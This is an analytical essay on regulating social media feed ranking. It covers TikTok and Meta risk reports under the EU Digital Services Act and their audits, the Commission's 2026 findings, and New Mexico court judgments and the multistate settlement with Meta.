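TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out a hashtag or keyword by March 2025. This is equivalent to at most 6% of its monthly users there, since every very large platform has at least 45 million. The figure doesn't measure whether those people then saw less of what they had filtered.

A screen-time tool can be widely adopted but have little effect, so regulators would learn more from its measured effect than from its adoption rate. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the European reports of TikTok and Meta with documents from American lawsuits. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of TikTok users had the daily screen-time reminder, which is on by default. But in the test of TikTok's 60-minute limit described in Kentucky's complaint, average use among teenagers fell by only a minute and a half a day. An expert for the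 plaintiffs reports a larger effect from tests of TikTok's screen-time tools, about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

The court documents also suggest that TikTok limited how well these tools could work. Its head of research and development wrote that the company could accept "a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time features for minors and excessive users. For a teenager who watches for about four hours a day, 5% is 12 minutes. TikTok was in effect using viewing time as a guardrail metric, so a reminder that persuaded teenagers to stop after an hour would have failed the launch test. This limit is directly relevant to whether TikTok's measures are "effective" under Article 35, but its European reports do not mention it.

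The lawsuit documents are imperfect evidence for judging the European reports, because many are undated or describe American users before TikTok introduced newer features. They still show that TikTok measures these effects in detail and so could report them.

### Meta, YouTube and X

Meta organises its assessments by type of content. In its first round, for 2024, it rated 122 risks before and after protections, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. In its 2025 reports, Meta sorts risks into 22 "problem areas" and treats recommender systems as an "influencing factor" that affects many of them. The evidence is again largely counts, such as the 6.8 million items Facebook removed in early 2025 under its policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta's reports largely omit engagement optimisation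 as a risk to health.

An internal Meta document, quoted by plaintiffs, contains a launch limit of the kind the European reports leave out. Each ranking change could worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for the general population. This looks like a greater tolerance for harm to teenagers, though Meta also has fewer teenage users to measure, so it might not have been able to detect changes small enough to enforce a stricter limit. Even so, if fifty launches each used the full allowance, the measure would get about 13% worse for teenagers and 5% worse for the general population.

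Google's reports on YouTube do not seem much more informative about ranking. The European advocacy groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the second round of reports from Meta, Google, TikTok and X. They called recommender systems the "least assessable" structural part of systemic risk. They also found that firms often mentioned consulting outsiders without linking the consultations to any change in their ratings or protections.

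X voluntarily published its live ranking weights in its August 2026 code release. X's risk assessment uses the usual method, in which inherent risk depends on probability and severity.

The risk reports tell the public little about what the feeds optimise. They describe general factors and list protections. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta and TikTok published almost nothing about internal experiments or the trade-offs between safety, engagement and revenue.

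Some firms have released their 2026 reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most now compare their treatment of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which also cover recommender systems. Meta says it has "fully integrated" the guidelines. TikTok still reports totals that are hard to interpret. It labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

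### Who checks the reports

Each platform hires its own auditor. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes the platform pay, though it forbids fees that depend on the result. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

X's current auditor, BDO, applied ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. It requires "reasonable assurance" that a firm complied in all material respects. An auditor using this standard needs criteria to judge the firm against, and the DSA doesn't say what a good risk assessment contains. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and "developing benchmarks, as needed", so X helped to set the criteria for its own audit, as well as choosing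 and paying the auditor.

BDO audited X and concluded that X had complied with all three parts of Article 27. The auditors questioned X's staff, read the terms of service and the public pages on recommendations, and confirmed that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. The steps BDO lists don't include checking whether the factors X named are the ones that most affect the order of posts. The audit covered August 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before X published its live weights, so at least in BDO's view a platform can comply with Article 27 while keeping its weights secret.

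An auditor must rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026) calculates that 79% of the ratings in the second round were positive and 6% negative, compared with 72% and 11% in the first. Yet 19 of the 21 platforms whose reports had been published received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG regards the figures as a steady improvement, but it is one of the main auditors, and lower auditing standards would produce the same trend.

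A negative overall opinion can also mean that the auditor reached no view on some provisions. In the latest audit of X that Albert discusses, BDO's opinion was negative only because the firm declined to judge ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. These included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which matter most for X's ranking.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors had also withheld opinions on the risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. Withholding an opinion is prudent for an accounting firm, but it removes independent scrutiny where regulators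 already suspect a problem.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. Its findings included basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems. It also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a protection. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. FTI expected X to consider that leaving them up might also add to the risk.

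X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required, and then replaced FTI with BDO. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules on auditing require it, but only one other platform did so between the first two rounds. A firm that belonged to the European Contact Group was also likely to withhold its opinion. FTI has remained strict elsewhere. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 it rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

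### Data for researchers

Article 40 gives researchers one route to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts, and another to non-public data. Researchers could not use the second route until the Commission adopted detailed rules in July 2025.

A researcher at a recognised institution can use the second route by applying through an EU portal. A national regulator checks the researcher's independence and data security, and whether the project concerns systemic risks or the measures against them. If the regulator is satisfied, it sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes if it doesn't hold the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The preamble to the rules mentions A/B test results as an example of what researchers might request. Such data could settle many questions that outsiders can't answer from feeds or code.

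So far the first route has been difficult to use. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard to obtain public data. It said their "burdensome" procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable information, according to The Mainstream's *EU regulators find Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*. X's handling of public data was among the ten provisions that BDO would not judge.

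The second route has a shorter history. X reported no requests for non-public data up to June 2025, but the new rules were not yet in place. Researchers who audited TikTok in April 2026 still used artificial accounts. One obstacle may be that researchers have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish information about the data that researchers can request, but an outsider is unlikely to know that a particular launch test took place.

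### Box-ticking, or a record to use later

Critics say the reports and audits mostly show whether platforms have done the paperwork. Liberties and EPD argue that the current approach risks rewarding platforms for compliance rather than for redesigning their systems. Albert found that auditors in the first round mainly checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a protection. A platform can pass such a check even if its protections don't work, so the audits are poor at detecting means-ends decoupling.

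According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a problem with Articles 34 and 35 is that they rely on "self-incrimination", because they require a firm that earns money from engagement to explain why its product is dangerous.

The case for the reports is that regulators can use even a poor one. If a platform has written that repeatedly showing people permitted videos may harm them, it can't later claim it never considered the risk. In its February 2026 preliminary findings on addictive design, which TikTok disputes, the European Commission drew on the company's risk assessments and its internal data and documents. An EU official quoted by RTÉ described "really serious shortcomings" in several of the assessments. Regulators could compare them only because TikTok had to produce one every year.

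I think both sides are right about the first rounds of reports, which are weak evidence that a feed is safe but useful evidence of what a firm acknowledged and failed to measure. If regulators use the reports mainly to build cases, lawyers will have a reason to make them vaguer. Article 34 partly counters this incentive because an inadequate assessment is itself a breach. It will do so more strongly if the Commission insists on results, such as the change in repeated videos when dispersion is switched on, than if it accepts another list of tools.

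## What regulators and courts have done about the gap

No general law requires a firm to rank its feed the way it promised. The regulators and states that acted against platforms in 2026 therefore had to argue that a firm had deceived the public, designed a harmful product, or failed to manage risks it was legally required to manage. A voluntary promise matters far more to a claim of deception than to the other two.

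### Where a promise has legal force

In a deception case, a state tries to show that a firm misled people about its product, so a promise can itself be the offence. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, for example, forbids misleading statements about goods and services and allows fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*.

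In a design case, the claimant has to show that the product caused harm. A firm can lose such a case even if it made no promises or kept every promise it made. A state may also bring a public nuisance claim, arguing that the harm has spread to the whole community, for instance to its schools and hospitals.

Under the DSA, the European Commission can find a platform in breach for assessing its risks poorly or doing too little about them, without having to prove a false statement or an injury.

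| Legal theory | What the claimant must prove | Role of a voluntary promise | Who used it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The firm misled the public | It can be the offence | New Mexico, in two cases; the states that settled with Meta |
| Harmful design | The product caused harm | None needed, though it may show what the firm knew | A user in Los Angeles; New Mexico, as a public nuisance |
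| Duty to manage risk | The firm's assessment or protections were inadequate | None needed | The European Commission |

Firms that make specific promises are the most exposed to deception law. American courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable customer would rely on. A state could try to prove that YouTube's reported 70% fall in viewing was false, but it would struggle to prove that about "time well spent" or "unregretted user-seconds".

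### The European Commission's findings

When the Commission thinks a platform has broken the DSA, it issues preliminary findings that set out its case. The platform can reply before any final decision. If that decision goes against the platform, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The Commission issued several preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026, and all were still preliminary in early December.

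The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission considered that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. It wants TikTok to redesign the core features instead of relying on optional controls, as the lawyer Barhebréus explains in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*.

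On 10 July the Commission made similar findings about Meta's services. It again named features including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). In April it had issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram failed to keep out children under 13.

On 24 July, two weeks after its findings on Meta, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's treatment of minors' accounts breached the Digital Services Act (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). TikTok allows 16- and 17-year-olds to make their accounts public, and can then recommend their videos to any other user. The Commission thinks TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos in the For You feed. TikTok could do this with a filter, without changing how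 it scores anything else.

The findings of 6 November deal most directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It objects to how TikTok assessed this risk and what TikTok did about it.

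In December 2021, nearly five years earlier, TikTok had promised to work on this problem. If the Commission confirms its findings, TikTok will have broken a legal duty, whether or not it kept that promise.

### Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury that had heard Zuckerberg testify found against Meta and YouTube in the case brought by Kaley, the 20-year-old user. Her lawyers had to link the apps to the harm she suffered, so they used Zuckerberg's statements to Congress to challenge his credibility, and the jury was not ruling on the statements themselves. A verdict about one person also can't set rules for how a company ranks other users' feeds.

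New Mexico's child safety case went further, because the state asked a judge to order Meta to change its products. The state sued in December 2023 for deception and public nuisance, and a jury decided the deception claim first. The judge told the jury to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. On 24 March the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

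The judge then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and ruled on 6 August. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people. This brings the total to $942 million. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years and cut the amount further because other companies had contributed to the harm.

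The judge found that Meta "optimizes its recommendation algorithms to maximize engagement and time spent", a rare court finding about what a ranking system optimises. It contradicts what Tessa Lyons of Instagram told a Tennessee court that same month. The judge relied largely on Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, and on internal papers. In one, from June 2023, Meta's researchers wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". However, the judge didn't distinguish between the formula, the launch tests and the teams' goals, and the judgment gives no weights that would settle the matter.

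The judge also found Meta's reports on the prevalence of harmful content, which Zuckerberg had recommended to Congress as a model for other platforms, insufficient to correct what Meta had misrepresented. One expert testified that the reports measure how well Meta does by its own ability to detect problems, not how often users run into them. The judge noted that app users had to go through several menus to find the reports.

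The judge barred Meta from recommending the accounts of New Mexico users under 18 to adults who aren't already connected to them. The evidence included an internal test from 2019, in which 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A Meta employee also wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

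The judge was much more cautious about addictive design and largely adopted measures that Meta had proposed. The judge did not order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, reasoning that changing features the whole industry uses is a job for legislators, and that forcing one company to change them could unreasonably harm its ability to compete.

Meta must report to the court on its compliance every six months for five years, in filings added to the case record. If it appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends.

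### Twenty-six false statements

New Mexico's other case against Meta is the most direct test so far of how far the law holds companies to their promises, because the whole claim was about what Meta had said. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

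On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. As Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the judge found that Facebook continued to make promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. One promise was to tell users when apps had misused their data, but Facebook notified people about just two apps out of thousands.

The penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted. The jury found 43,899,725 violations, an average of about 1.7 million for each false statement, in a state of roughly two million people. At $5,000 per violation, the total would have been almost $219.5 billion. Mathew cut the rate by nearly nine-tenths, to about $570. The size of the award is therefore a poor measure of how badly Meta broke its word.

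Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion. It argued that a huge penalty would violate the constitutional bans on excessive fines, and that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered because of them. The last argument is serious for cases about public promises, because few users read a chief executive's posts or watch congressional hearings. The jury in the child safety case at least had to count people who would have acted differently. But if a state always had to find users who had read a promise, a firm could safely mislead regulators, journalists and investors, and through them the public.

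New Mexico's attorney general says that Meta has signalled it will appeal, and that an appeal could take three or four years, with interest accruing at 15% a year. Mathew had not yet decided whether to appoint an independent monitor. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) notes that the case covered content moderation as well as privacy. But no court has yet issued a similar judgment over a promise about how a feed weighs engagement against wellbeing.

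### Meta's settlement with the states

The multistate case in Oakland combined the deception and design arguments. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by young people (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026) and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13. Meta settled in the second week of the trial, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the day the parties filed it.

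Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, count 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Other reports give smaller numbers, probably because some states were not part of the Oakland lawsuit and need judgments of their own. PPC Land added up the payments in the agreement's exhibits:

| Payment | Amount | Is it guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
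| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | Yes |
| Settlement of separate complaints about Facebook users' data | $459 million | Yes |
| The states' costs | $75 million | Yes |
| Ten further instalments | $5.02 billion | No |

Meta owes at least about $12.2 billion and at most $17.2 billion. It pays the last $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under similar restrictions for teenagers and their richest owners also face comparable payments. Meta has urged its rivals to follow, saying that the protections will only be truly effective if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too (Meta, 2026). This is a fair point about teenagers who would otherwise switch apps. Wider adoption would also spare Meta from competing under stricter rules than its rivals, though Meta would then have to pay more.

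Several terms affect what teenagers see or how long they can watch:

| Term | Does it apply by default? |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Meta's apps | Yes, and only a parent can loosen it |
| No access from midnight to 6 am | Yes |
| Hidden counts of likes and reactions | Yes, and only a parent can show them |
| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day | Yes |
| A chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | No, the teenager or a parent has to choose it |
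| Autoplay switched off | No, the teenager or a parent has to choose it |

Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two-hour limit. If the rivals come under equivalent rules, the limit drops to an hour per app and the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the optional feed.

The ranked feed is the main feature that stays on by default, and few people have switched off ranked feeds before. More may do so here, because within ten days of identifying a new account, Meta has to ask the teenager whether to switch. It must ask again every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect either answer. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that parents can make the chronological feed compulsory. The settlement lets Meta keep moderating that feed, which may limit the extra untrustworthy content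 that appeared in chronological feeds in Meta's 2020 experiment.

The settlement leaves infinite scroll alone, as Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law project complained that it relies on parents and doesn't address default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. These omissions don't show that a court would have refused to order more, because neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*.

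Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement also bars it from making "further false, misleading, or deceptive statements around its safety features", according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). If Meta again published a flattering figure like the one for Take a Break, the states could argue that it had broken a court order as well as consumer law.

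### An auditor with access but little power

Meta and a committee of up to six state attorney general offices will choose an independent auditor to check Meta's compliance for five years. The auditor can question staff and examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal messages as far as the work requires, which is far more access than researchers normally get. Unlike auditors under the DSA, this one needs the states' approval and can report concerns directly to them.

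Despite this access, the auditor has limited powers. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The audit covers the terms of the settlement, which include nothing about the weights in Meta's ranking formula or the metrics it uses to approve launches.

Some of the required data would let the auditor answer questions that earlier lawsuits left open. Meta has to show the auditor how well the pauses work for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day, and separately for those who average at least 90. Nobody outside Meta could get this kind of figure for Take a Break. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the results. New Mexico's judge took the better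 approach by requiring Meta to file its progress reports with the court.

### Section 230 and free speech

Meta has two main legal defences for its ranking. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The second is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Platforms argue that this protection covers their choices about which posts to show.

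Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's prosecutors tried to avoid Section 230 by suing Meta under consumer protection law. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the suit targets Meta's own design choices and deceptive statements, not what users posted. This argument is convincing for the deception claims, because a firm's description of its product is the firm's own speech, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

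The nuisance claim was harder, because some of the harm reached teenagers through other people's posts and messages. The judge decided that the duty Meta had allegedly broken did not come from its role as a publisher, because the state was objecting to the design of the platforms. Earlier rulings were consistent with this. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In 2025, Nevada's highest court allowed a claim that TikTok had failed to provide a reasonably safe app.

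The judge also relied on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok from certain claims, because the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity. This reasoning may help platforms in the long run, because if a ranking is the firm's own expression, the firm loses Section 230 protection but has a stronger First Amendment argument. The Nevada court's approach avoids this problem by treating the app as a product that should be reasonably safe.

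The First Amendment argument matters most when a law or court order would change the feed itself. California's S.B. 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors, and Meta (2025) sued, arguing that this violates the First Amendment. In New Mexico, the judge rejected Section 230 as a defence to liability, and Meta still had to pay. But he cited both Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons not to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, because those features directly affect how content appears. News From The States likewise reports that he repeatedly cited both as limits on what he could order.

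A consent judgment doesn't settle the constitutional question, because a company can agree to limits that a court could not have imposed on it. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay may be right politically when she told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve the new protections, Meta had admitted that its design can be regulated. But the agreement explicitly sets no precedent for states that stayed out.

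### What the remedies change in the ranking

None of the American remedies requires Meta to change its scoring weights, launch metrics or team goals. New Mexico's ban on recommending teenagers' accounts to unconnected adults is probably valuable, but it only filters out some recommendations, and Instagram can rank the remaining accounts as before. The chronological feed removes engagement predictions only for users who choose it.

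The daily limit could affect the ranking indirectly by making some engagement impossible to gain. According to internal data presented at the New Mexico trial, the top 1% of the state's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. A two-hour limit would cut that by more than half, and no ranking change could recover the time unless a parent loosened the limit or the teenager switched to long videos. But the limit has no effect on a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram, and Meta still gains if a more compelling feed raises that to 80.

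Narayanan testified in the New Mexico case that Meta could give safety and wellbeing more weight in what it optimises, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over the long run instead of in the very short experiments he found were common there. The judgment quotes these suggestions and holds that Meta created a public nuisance by optimising engagement in ways that harmed teenagers, but it doesn't order Meta to adopt any of them. A judge would find it difficult to write such an order, because somebody would have to decide how much engagement Meta should give up and check thousands of launches to see whether it had done so.

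The Commission is better placed to try, because the DSA already requires every very large platform to reduce the risks of its recommender system. If the Commission confirms its November findings, TikTok will have to make its feed respond less strongly when a vulnerable user lingers on sad videos. TikTok could add another optional control, or it could accept a numerical limit in its ranking system on the share of anyone's feed that such videos may fill.
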